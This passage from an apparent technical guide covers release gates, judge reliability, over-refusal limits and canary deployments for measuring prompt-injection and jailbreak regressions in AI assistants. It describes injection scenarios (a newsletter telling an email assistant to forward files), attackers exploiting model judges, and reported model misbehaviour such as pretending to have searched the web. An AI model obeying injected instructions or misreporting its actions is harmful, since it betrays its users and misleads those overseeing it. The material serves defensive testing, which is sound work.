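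That judge was accurate enough for its task, but not for measuring attacks that rarely succeed. With a true attack success rate of 1%, it would report about 4%, and nearly four fifths of the reported successes would be false. The correction wouldn't help much, because three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so a reported 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 4%. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 labelled failures with no false alarms.

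It usually takes less work for people to review every success that the judge reports. In the earlier example, reviewing 189 attempts would remove the 99 false successes and leave 90 real ones. Another ten real successes would remain undetected among the 9,811 attempts that the judge marked as failed. A random sample of 300 of those attempts would have less than a one-in-three chance of including any of the ten. To estimate how many successes the judge misses, the team can instead give it transcripts of known successes from earlier tests and count how many it marks as successes.

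The kind of judge also affects which errors to expect.

| Judge | What it checks | How it can report a false success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Whether the reply contains a set phrase, such as "marigold" | The assistant quotes the phrase while warning about it | Harmful replies in other words |
| Check of the system's final state | What changed in the test environment, such as sent messages or deleted files | The employee had asked for the same action | A misleading summary, or an action that the check's author didn't think of |
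| Model judge | The meaning of the reply and the actions taken | The reply opens compliantly but contains nothing harmful | A refusal followed by the forbidden content |
| Human review | Anything in the record | Reviewers interpret the rules differently or get tired | Subtle harm in a long transcript |

When an attack tries to make the assistant take an action, checking the final state is usually the best way to tell whether it succeeded. If a test newsletter contains instructions to forward a file, the team can check the test account's outbox rather than rely on the assistant's description of what it did. Anthropic uses programs that make this kind of check to verify attacks in its browser tests. When a jailbreak only produces forbidden text, there is no action to check, so a person or an automated judge has to read the reply.

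Model judges are particularly risky in an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and that an attacker rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit its mistakes. Many attacks would then be counted as successes even though they hadn't hijacked the assistant. The researchers manually verified their own attacks for this reason, and the email team could do the same for any attack that would block a release.

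### What five judges can disagree about

A panel of judges can reduce the influence of any single judge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models. A fast scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks, and five models, each from a different vendor, then judged each flagged reply. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five found the reply harmful.

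Among the five judges, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the 6,840 flagged attempts, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. The other four judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but Gemini agreed with them on only 53% to 59%. When Gemini voted no, the other four all had to vote yes for the attempt to count, so one strict judge had considerable influence over the totals. An earlier panel of three included a judge so lenient that it confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged attempts and added almost no information.

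The number of votes required also changed which model looked worse. When one vote was enough, the success rate was 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. With four votes required, it was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, and with all five, 1.37% and 4.11%. A team that picked the threshold after seeing the results could have made either one look safer. Fable 5, the third model, had the lowest rate at every threshold.

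Franco acknowledges that the panel can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the fast scorer missed. One of the Fable 5.1 campaigns also used a different scorer, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the attempts flagged there, compared with 54.4% and 59.9% for the other two models under the same kind of attack. Fable 5.1's replies may have been more clearly harmful, or the new scorer may have flagged only the obvious cases and missed more of the rest. The panel's votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

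Judges need to read the whole reply, because its opening can be misleading. In a small manual check of unanimous verdicts, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a defensive statement or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied the harmful content anyway. Nobody has audited the panel's verdicts on a large scale, so errors shared by all five judges could go unnoticed.

### Rerunning the baseline

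If the attacks, the judge or the test environment changes, the baseline's old score is no longer a fair comparison. For example, in one test Anthropic gives coding agents 61 malicious requests, ten times each, and measures how often they refuse. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reported a 95.24% refusal rate for Opus 4.8. In the July card for Opus 5, it reported 89.42% for the same model and attributed such shifts to updates to the evaluation.

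Opus 5 scored 89.00% on the updated test, 0.42 percentage points below its predecessor's new score, which is easily small enough to be noise. Using the predecessor's old score would make the fall look like more than six points. The update also moved Opus 4.8 from ahead of Sonnet 5, which scored 92.37% in both cards, to behind it.

Even a minor fix to the grading can shift scores. Anthropic changed how its test of political even-handedness graded replies that partly appeared in unusual formats, and the results for earlier models moved slightly. It had not rerun Fable 5 on the new version, so it left that model out of the comparison. A release gate should likewise compare a candidate's score with a baseline score only if both were graded the same way.

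If only the judge has changed, the team can rescore the baseline's saved transcripts instead of repeating the attacks. Comparing the two judges' scores on those transcripts also shows how much of the shift in attack success rate comes from the judge. If the attacks or the environment have changed, the team has to run the baseline again before the developer retires its model.

### Tuning to the suite

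A team that sees which attacks succeed will try to stop those particular attacks. The easiest fix for the marigold newsletter is to tell the assistant in the system prompt never to write "marigold" at an email's request. The test would then pass, but a newsletter asking for "geranium" might work as well as before. Few people would add such a crude rule on purpose, but dozens of small edits, each kept because it improved the score, can have a similar effect.

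Nasr and colleagues found this weakness in a published defence whose prompt wording was automatically optimised to block known attacks. Adaptive attackers beat it 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the method. They also broke defences that relied on training the model itself on examples of attacks.

Tuning can also make a good candidate look bad. If the team has spent months adjusting the baseline's prompt to defeat its frozen set, the baseline will do unusually well on those attacks, and an equally secure candidate with a new prompt will look like a regression. To detect tuning, the team can keep some scenarios hidden from the people who edit the bundle. A version that does much better on the visible scenarios than on hidden ones of similar difficulty has probably been fitted to the test. Once someone has used a hidden scenario to fix a problem, the team needs to replace it.

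### Testing the system that users get

Many published tests, including Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 with malicious requests, leave out production safeguards. Leaving them out makes models easier to compare, but a deployer that tested this way would not notice a change to its own filters.

Suppose a new model cuts the success rate of hostile emails from 10% to 5% before filtering. The same release also raises the filter's blocking threshold, so the filter stops only 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, down from 95%. The success rate against the complete assistant then rises from 0.5% to 1.0%. A test of the model alone would show the success rate halving, even though it doubled for the complete assistant. The email team should base its release decision on tests of the complete bundle and use tests without filters to find out which part caused a change.

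Missing tools cause a similar problem. If the test version of the assistant can't send messages outside the company, no attack can make it leak a file to a stranger, and the team will record a perfect result for an action that was impossible. The team can test this safely with a "send" tool that behaves like the real one but delivers everything to a test account.

The hostile text also has to reach the model. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test efficient but doesn't measure any protection that comes from never opening the page. For the email assistant, a change to the search index could matter more than a change to the model. If the model obeys a hostile document 2% of the times it reads it, and the new index retrieves that document in 30% of searches instead of 10%, the success rate per search rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. A test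 that gives the document directly to the model would show 2% with either index. Running the search as users would, and recording whether it returned the hostile document, would reveal the increase and its cause.

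## How is a release gate built, and what happens when a candidate fails?

Even with good measurements, the team must decide whether to release, and people who want to ship will tend to read a doubtful result as a pass. A release gate limits this by setting the rules before anyone sees the results. The rules must also cover failed candidates, because many will be worth repairing and some will contain urgent fixes.

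### From proposal to decision

Suppose someone wants to cut 15 lines from the email assistant's system prompt to save money. The team could handle the proposal in seven steps:

1. Record the change. The record covers every part of both bundles, including settings left at their defaults. If the candidate also contains a new filter threshold, the team splits it into two candidates so that it can tell which edit caused a failure.
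2. Choose the affected vectors. A shorter system prompt could affect all of them, while a new folder in the search index mainly affects injections that arrive in documents.
3. Freeze the thresholds. The team writes down the limits for each vector, the number of attempts, the version of the judge and what it will do if the result is unclear.
4. Run the baseline and the candidate together. The team alternates between them, so that any change on the model developer's servers affects both.
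5. Compute an interval for the change in attack success rate on each vector.
6. Decide. The candidate passes on a vector if the whole interval lies below the margin, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the margin, the result is unresolved, and the candidate stays out of production until someone resolves it.
7. Log the decision, with the results, the thresholds, the name of the person who approved it and a list of earlier candidates that failed.

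A candidate can pass this gate even though it is measurably worse. If the interval for the rise in attack success rate runs from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points and the margin is 1 point, the regression is real but within the limit. The log should still record the regression, because several of these can add up.

The second step is easy to get wrong because people tend to test for the effect they intended. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Each category gets its own tests, although one incident can fall into several. The email team might add the supplier folder to improve factual accuracy and test only for accuracy. Going through all six categories would prompt the team to ask who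 else can write to the folder. For vectors that seem unaffected, the team can still run a small frozen set of attacks in case it is wrong.

The team should base the margin on how much harm it is willing to accept. If it expects about 400 hostile emails a month, each additional percentage point of attack success means four more hijackings a month. A team that could tolerate four more would set the margin at 1 point. The estimate of 400 may be a poor guess, but stating it gives the team a basis for correcting the margin after incidents.

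### Ceilings, margins and zero tolerance

Besides a margin, a gate can set an absolute ceiling on the attack success rate, or block a candidate after a single success of a particularly serious kind. Each rule misses something:

| Rule for injections by email | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: success rate below 4% | A candidate that is too easy to attack, whatever came before it | A jump from 0.2% to 3.5% in one release |
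| Margin: a rise of less than 1 point | That sudden jump | A long series of small rises |
| Zero tolerance: no password sent to a stranger | One confirmed success | A rare failure that never happened during the test |

Small rises in the attack success rate can accumulate. Suppose the first baseline has a true rate of 2%, and the team ships one release a month, each raising that rate by 0.4 percentage points.

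| Releases since the start | True success rate | Rise on the previous release | Within the 1-point margin? | Below the 4% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.4 points | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.4 points | Yes | No |
| 9 | 5.6% | 0.4 points | Yes | No |
| 12 | 6.8% | 0.4 points | Yes | No |

After a year, the assistant is more than three times as easy to hijack, yet even a perfectly accurate test would have passed every release if the gate had used only the margin. The ceiling would have stopped the sixth release at the latest. The team could also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as January's release, and allow a total rise of 1.5 points. This would catch the drift earlier, but the comparison works only while the developer still serves January's model.

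A team can check a candidate against a ceiling on attack success rate without comparing it to an old model, but the result depends on the attacks. When the team adds stronger attacks to its suite, an unchanged assistant can exceed the ceiling. Blocking the candidate then achieves little, because the version already in production is just as vulnerable. The team needs to fix production, and it should release a candidate that lowers the rate from 10% to 6%, even if the ceiling is 4%, because blocking it would keep users on the worse version.

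Zero tolerance for successful attacks is appropriate where a single one would be a disaster, but a candidate is more likely to pass if it is tested fewer times, so the gate has to set a minimum number of attempts. For the worst outcomes, it is usually better to make the action impossible. For example, if the assistant can't read stored passwords, the team doesn't need to estimate how often it would leak them.

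### Usefulness needs its own gate

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a gate that measures only attacks would pass a useless candidate. Over many releases, it would also favour edits that make the assistant refuse more often. The team needs separate limits on how far ordinary task success may fall and how much over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests, may rise.

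These limits need harmless test cases that resemble attacks. An employee might ask for a summary of a security bulletin that quotes a prompt injection, or tell the assistant to do what Maria asks in her email. A candidate that treats too many inputs as attacks will fail on such requests long before it fails on ordinary ones.

Combining security and usefulness into one score could hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports them separately. In its coding tests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. But on sensitive requests that Claude should help with, such as testing a website for weaknesses, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 98.4%. An average of the two measures would show only an improvement. The drop is weak evidence of a real loss,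 since it amounts to about eight more failures in 610 runs. Each request was run ten times, so those failures could all have come from a single request.

Filters can reduce usefulness too. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave its cyber filters a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless work. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's. A company that writes security software could reasonably treat the upgrade from Opus 5 as a failure on usefulness, while a travel agency might never notice the filters.

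### A result that shows neither safety nor regression

Suppose 24 of 1,200 email injections succeed against the baseline and 30 of 1,200 against the shorter prompt. These are constructed figures, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent. The rates are 2.0% and 2.5%, a rise of 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.61 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.5 points

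The margin is 1 point, so the candidate does not pass. But the corresponding lower bound is about −0.5 points, so the test hasn't shown that the candidate is any worse. The 4% ceiling doesn't decide the result either, because the upper bound on the candidate's own rate is about 3.4%.

The team could have predicted that an unclear result was likely. With 1,200 attempts on each version and a margin of 1 percentage point, the non-inferiority test would reject nearly half of candidates whose true attack success rate equaled the 2% baseline. The team now has three realistic options.

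The team can run more trials. If the candidate is truly no worse than the baseline, about 2,400 attempts per version would give it an 80% chance of passing. If the true rise is 0.5 points, the same chance takes about 10,900 attempts per version. Extra trials are therefore worth running if the team has reason to think the measured gap was luck, but are inefficient otherwise.

The team can't keep adding attempts until the candidate passes, because each new check gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. It could plan two checks from the start and allow a 2.5% error rate at each, which replaces 1.645 in the formula with 1.96. Suppose the second check covers 4,800 attempts per version, including the original 1,200. If 96 succeed against the baseline and 106 against the candidate, the upper bound is about 0.8 points and the candidate passes. If 144 succeed against the candidate instead, the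 interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, which is clear evidence of a regression but not proof that it exceeds the margin.

A restricted release limits the harm if the candidate is worse. With 400 hostile emails a month, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the attack success rate would cause six more hijackings a month if every employee had the new prompt. If only a tenth of employees had it, and they received a tenth of the hostile mail, there would be about one extra hijacking every seven weeks. The team could choose employees with no access to confidential documents, or switch off external sending for those who get the new prompt. Anthropic similarly limits direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations.

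The third option is to refuse the change. That is the obvious choice for 15 lines of prompt, since the old version works and the savings are small. Refusing is harder when the candidate contains a new model and the old model is about to be retired.

More trials can't resolve every inconclusive result. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a version with reduced safety training could run deceptive influence campaigns. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range associated with the company's threshold for high risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. Repeating the test would have fixed neither problem. Anthropic released the model, noted that the fully trained version refused the tasks, and began work on a better test.

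### Two published designs

Chishti and colleagues, whose small experiment on Claude models was described earlier, also propose a compatibility gate based on a production contract, which lists measurable rules for how the application must behave. The tests fall into risk categories, and the gate compares each category's score with the contract. If any category falls short, the team reviews the update and can adapt the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback before testing again.

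Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. Database code must pass more than 95% of its tests plus some mandatory ones, structured output must follow the required format every time, and security audits must find no violations. These limits are all absolute, so a fall from 99.9% to 95.1% on the database tests would pass, although failures would have risen from one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

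The limits are also hard to interpret without the number of runs. Chishti and colleagues admit that the thresholds in their experiment were "intuitive" and not statistically calibrated. They leave open how to set thresholds for different risks, how many runs a decision needs and how to control the cost. Their most useful contribution is probably scoring each category separately.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate in regular use. The product was a marketing assistant built from eight cooperating agents, still in internal testing and running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times, with a set of test questions that grew from 59 to 133. It measured five things:

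| Measure | Required to pass |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | At least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% |

The gate labeled a build PROMOTE if it met every requirement, ROLLBACK if any score fell below 70% of its target, and HOLD otherwise. ROLLBACK here meant rejecting the build before release, while HOLD left it for engineers to examine. The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and flagged two for rollback.

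The two rejected runs, the first two in the series, both scored 100% on tasks but only 50% on citing sources, so a gate that checked only task success would have passed them. By the third run, the citation score was 100%. This is decent evidence that separate measures can catch a large, consistent fault that a single headline score misses.

The safety score never caused a rejection, and removing it would not have changed any of the 38 decisions, so they are not evidence that gates improve security. The score changed only when the number of questions did. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions and 96% in all eight with 106. Either no release affected security, or the tests couldn't detect the effects. When the set grew from 88 questions to 106, the score fell from 98% to 96%, which doubled the failure rate. The gate had only absolute limits and didn't rerun the old build on the new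 questions, so there was no way to tell whether the new build was less safe or the new questions were harder.

The 70% rule is also far too lenient for security, because an assistant that failed a third of its safety tests would only have been held for examination. The warning zone for obeying attackers probably shouldn't be the same as the one for citing sources badly.

The study had no comparable project that shipped without the gate to serve as a control. Instead, Maiorano recalculated the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the behavioural checks, all 38 runs would have passed, including the two "severe failures". But the gate's own threshold defined a severe failure, so the full gate was almost certain to catch any. The finding that no promoted build later triggered a rollback has the same weakness, because the gate decided both promotions and rollbacks.

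To compare the gate with human opinion, two people rated 60 individual answers without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but with the gate on only 67% and 63%, and for one of them the agreement was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement arose because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 answers it rejected for being slow, which a reader can't see. However, a model judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

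The published pseudocode wrongly treats higher values as better for every measure, so a literal implementation would reject a build for answering too quickly. The reported decisions don't follow that rule, so the working gate must handle response time differently. The error is still a good reason to test a gate before relying on it. The email team could submit the baseline as a candidate, which should pass, and then a copy with its injection warnings deleted, which should fail if those warnings have any effect.

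### Repairing a candidate that fails

Retraining can remove the cause of a failure, but a deployer using another company's model usually can't retrain it, and a developer may decide not to wait. Anthropic found that some of Fable 5.1's training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. It removed those tasks from later training runs, so only later models get the full benefit.

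Patching the prompt is much quicker. Before Fable 5.1's launch, Anthropic reviewers found that in conversations about self-harm, the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way to cope. Anthropic added lines to the claude.ai system prompt to discourage this. The patch only partly solved the problem and applied only on claude.ai. Anthropic urged developers who build on the model to add comparable protections.

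A broader test from the same card shows how much a model's safety results can depend on the system prompt. Anthropic sent the models clearly harmful requests in seven languages, both through the developer interface with no system prompt and through claude.ai. The table gives the share of replies that helped with the harmful requests.

| Model | Developer interface, no prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
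| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Upgrading from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 made no difference to harmful replies for claude.ai users, but increased them by about three quarters for a developer with no system prompt. These figures exaggerate the danger because the grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. As in Anthropic's earlier evaluation of Opus 5, the comparison was between a whole system prompt and none. Even so, a release gate could correctly pass this upgrade for one developer and correctly fail it for another. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%.

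Other developers can sometimes copy a patch. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes the current and earlier prompts of claude.ai and its mobile apps. It doesn't publish those of Claude Code or Claude Cowork, so outsiders can't easily check whether a fix reached those products. The email team has the same problem on a smaller scale if the company runs three assistants on one model and patches only the one that failed.

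A shared filter can protect every product that uses it, but how much it helps depends on the model. In Anthropic's coding test with the stronger attacker, adding probes cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts for Fable 5.1, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5 with extended thinking. Fable 5.1 was therefore less safe than Sonnet 5 without probes but safer with them.

A filter can also weaken protection against other attacks, as Fable 5.1's fallback to older models may have done. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards against injection, the fallback happened in about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts with fallback and 1% of the rest, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. A team that adds a filter to fix one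 attack vector should rerun the tests for all the others with the filter in place.

Removing a permission is the most dependable repair, because it still works when an attack fools the model. If the shorter prompt makes the assistant more likely to forward documents to strangers, the team could restrict sending to addresses that the employee has written to before, but the assistant could then no longer reply to a new customer. The team could let employees approve each new address, although people who are asked 20 times a day will soon stop reading the request. The repaired candidate then goes through both the security and usefulness gates again.

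Sometimes the team will decide to ship a candidate that failed, using a waiver that records the failure. For the email assistant, the waiver might record that the shorter prompt has an unresolved rise of up to 1.5 points on email injections, that external sending will stay off, and that the waiver ends in 30 days. One named person signs it, preferably someone who would have to answer for a leak rather than the person with the deadline. When the waiver expires, the team either shows that the candidate meets the limit or removes it.

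A waiver should not change the thresholds. If the team raises the margin from 1 point to 2 to let one candidate pass, every later candidate gets the same allowance. The team should also keep using the last version that passed as the baseline, not the waived version, because otherwise the next release could regress by another point. If half of all releases need a waiver, either the thresholds are unrealistic or the tests are too small to pass good candidates.

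### Delay, and fixes that can't wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to stop harmful use. The filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

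This is separate from the six-week delay in the headline. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, that delay moved the initial training of the next model from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it.

In the release pause, the developer accepted a commercial loss because a safeguard fell short. But the quoted passage gives no measurement, threshold or list of affected models, so it isn't clear whether the models failed a preset gate or managers made a judgement. The passage also concerns misuse by customers, and better misuse filters might not protect someone who receives a hostile email. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic had instead made its imperfect filters cautious and shipped the model. Customers got the model sooner, but the filters blocked some of their work.

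Much of a deployer's cost is in testing. Maiorano's full set of 133 questions took about 13 minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds. At that speed, testing one vector on one version would take two hours for 1,200 attempts run one after another, or 18 hours for 10,900. Running them in parallel would be faster but cost the same. Testing five vectors on two versions, with 10,900 attempts per vector on each version, would take 109,000 runs. That would cost about $2,200 at two cents per run, or $54,500 if each run is a long browser session costing 50 cents. Few companies would pay that to remove 15 lines from a prompt. They could instead combine a month of small edits into one candidate and test the edits separately only if it fails, but one edit's improvement could then hide another's harm.

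A team has much less reason to wait when the candidate fixes a weakness that attackers are already using. Suppose 200 emails a day contain a new attack that works 10% of the time, and a new filter rule would cut that to 1%. Each day of delay allows 18 more hijackings, so a full test lasting three days would allow 54. If the rushed rule has a one-in-ten chance of opening another weakness that causes five hijackings a day, it would add an expected 1.5 hijackings over the same three days. The team should ship the rule quickly unless it has badly misjudged these numbers.

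An emergency rule still needs a short test before release. In an hour or two, the team can check that the rule stops the attack, that none of the zero-tolerance outcomes occurs and that ordinary mail still gets through, since a rule could stop every attack by blocking every message from suppliers. The full suite can run after release, with a deadline for finishing it and a named person who will withdraw the rule if the rule fails. The team should reserve this faster route for changes that close a known hole, because otherwise people will soon start describing ordinary updates as security fixes.

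## What can a canary deployment reveal about security?

A candidate that passes the release gate can still behave differently in production, so the team first releases it to a few users as a canary. This works well for catching faults that affect many requests, but it seldom reveals a rise in attack success rate, because few of those users will be attacked before the canary ends. The team has to send its own attacks through the canary to learn much about security.

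### The stages

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, treats a canary as an experiment in which the users who keep the old version serve as the control group. The email assistant's release could have four stages:

1. Shadow run: the candidate processes copies of real inputs, but nobody receives its answers and its tool calls have no effect.
2. Internal users: the people who build the assistant use the candidate for their own email.
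3. Small share: one employee in fifty gets the candidate.
4. Wider steps: the team raises the share until everyone has it.

Advice on timing varies. tianpan.co (2026), a personal engineering blog, gives a standard ramp of 1% of traffic for four to eight hours, 5% for 12 to 24 hours, and then 20% and 50% for a day each. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel spends six hours on each step, while Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to deploy everywhere.

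Such schedules can catch many ordinary faults. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canaries has concerned software judged on engagement or system metrics, such as error rates. A successful attack may not change either kind of metric.

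The internal stage is useful only if staff run what customers will get. When Claude Code's quality fell in early 2026, some Anthropic staff were using a build for testing new features, and an unrelated internal experiment made one of the faults harder to reproduce. The company promised to have more staff use the exact public build. The email team has a further problem, because its engineers probably get less mail from strangers than the sales department does.

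### Making the comparison fair

The team should choose canary users at random and keep each one on the same version throughout, which tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) calls critical. If the software instead sent a random 1% of requests to the candidate, and each employee made 100 requests, about 63% of employees would use the candidate at least once.

Switching users between versions can also make it hard to tell which version caused a failure. Suppose the candidate reads a hostile email, and the text stays in the conversation history. If the employee's next request goes to the baseline, the email might hijack that version instead, and the log would record the failure under the wrong version. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request in this way. The email team should assign versions by mailbox, so that an employee's phone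 and laptop use the same one. Streaming services can assign them by device instead, as in a test described in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

Choosing canary users at random can be riskier than a team wants, because some of them may have access to confidential documents. The team might prefer to start with employees who can't open those documents, but these employees may also receive fewer attacks than everyone else. Drawing both the canary and the control group at random from these employees keeps the comparison fair, but the result would provide little evidence about departments with more access, such as finance.

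The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because many other conditions change over time, for example between weekdays and weekends. If a phishing campaign began on the morning of the release, a before-and-after comparison would make the candidate look worse than it is.

Comparing a canary with a concurrent control can miss changes that affect both. When a model provider silently updates its service, as Chishti and colleagues describe, the update can reach the canary and the control together. Both may become easier to attack while the difference between them stays the same. The team can't use its canary to hold back an update that reaches both versions at once, so it also needs absolute limits, such as a maximum success rate for test attacks on either version.

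Finally, the team needs rules for stopping the canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit stop condition, explicit authority to stop, and a candidate that can't change itself during the canary. If the assistant rewrites its own instructions partway through, the team is no longer testing the bundle that passed the gate.

One confirmed leak should stop the canary at once. Noisier signals need a test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes one that Netflix uses to stop canaries automatically. Widening the release should require a minimum number of attacks as well as a minimum number of hours, since a quiet weekend might include no attacks.

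The team can also test automatic rollback by releasing a deliberately bad build and checking that the system withdraws it before the first step ends, as arc42's *Canary deployment* suggests. For the email assistant, the bad build could be a copy with its output filter switched off, available only to test accounts.

### Why live traffic seldom exposes a regression

Suppose a hypothetical assistant handles a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack. A canary with 1% of the traffic gets 10,000 requests a day, including one attack on average. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected wait for a successful attack on the canary falls from 50 days to about 17.

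A canary lasting 24 to 48 hours will probably end before any attack succeeds. Over 48 hours, the chance of at least one success is about 4% at the old rate and 12% at the new one. The canary would therefore show no successful attacks about 88% of the time, even though attacks had become three times as likely to succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise statistically, the canary would need about 140 attacks, or more than four months of traffic, even if the team knew the baseline's rate exactly. By contrast, a fault that broke 20% of ordinary requests would cause 2,000 failures on the first day.

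A wider release receives more attacks but also exposes more people. The next table applies the slower version of the tianpan.co ramp to the same traffic.

| Stage | Attacks on the candidate | Expected successes at 2% | Expected successes at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 8 hours | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5% for 24 hours | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 20% for 24 hours | 20 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% for 24 hours | 50 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

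Even with the regression, there is about a 73% chance that no attack succeeds in the first two stages. Most of the evidence arrives when half the users already have the candidate. These figures also assume that the team notices every successful attack. If it notices only half, the expected waits double.

The email assistant's canary would be even slower. If the company receives 400 hostile emails a month, a canary group of one employee in fifty would get about eight of them. The expected wait for a successful attack would be about six months at the old success rate and two months at the new one.

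The real frequency of attacks is hard to estimate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. If each of the canary's 10,000 daily requests opened one random page from that collection, the canary would reach an injected page about every 12 days. This estimate is rough because the search missed unfamiliar wording, the pages were concentrated on 285 hosts, and many of the injections were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away from their content. The search also did not cover email.

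The rate of attacks can also change quickly. In scans of the web, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. A mass campaign could send a canary hundreds of attacks in one morning, but the team can't count on a campaign happening during the test.

The attacks that do arrive during a canary may miss weaknesses that are new in the candidate, because attackers mostly developed them against the baseline or other existing systems. An attacker who does find a new weakness during the canary has a reason to wait, because the same email will work on far more people after the full release. A clean canary is therefore weak evidence about attacks in the following month, even if it received many attacks.

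### Replaying traffic in a shadow run

A shadow run can use all the traffic without putting users at risk, but every request has to run twice. In the example, the candidate would face 100 attacks a day instead of one. At a 6% success rate, about six would succeed on the first day, compared with two against the baseline. Within four days, each version would have faced about 370 attacks, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the rise if the attacks were independent.

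Google calls this technique traffic teeing and warns that it works less well for systems that store information, because the copies can affect the original. The problem would be worse for an assistant with working tools, which would send every supplier a second reply, so the team has to intercept the candidate's tool calls and return simulated results.

Nubank, a digital bank, used such interception with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank screened models and settings for a customer-support agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations before trying the chosen model on real customers. This method tests the agent's decisions but not the systems behind its tools, so a simulated "send" tool for the email assistant wouldn't reveal whether the real one checks permissions.

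Realistic invented results are difficult to produce. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a candidate model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the replay and the production environment caused most of the largest errors.

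Better records can make a replay more convincing. In a separate test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

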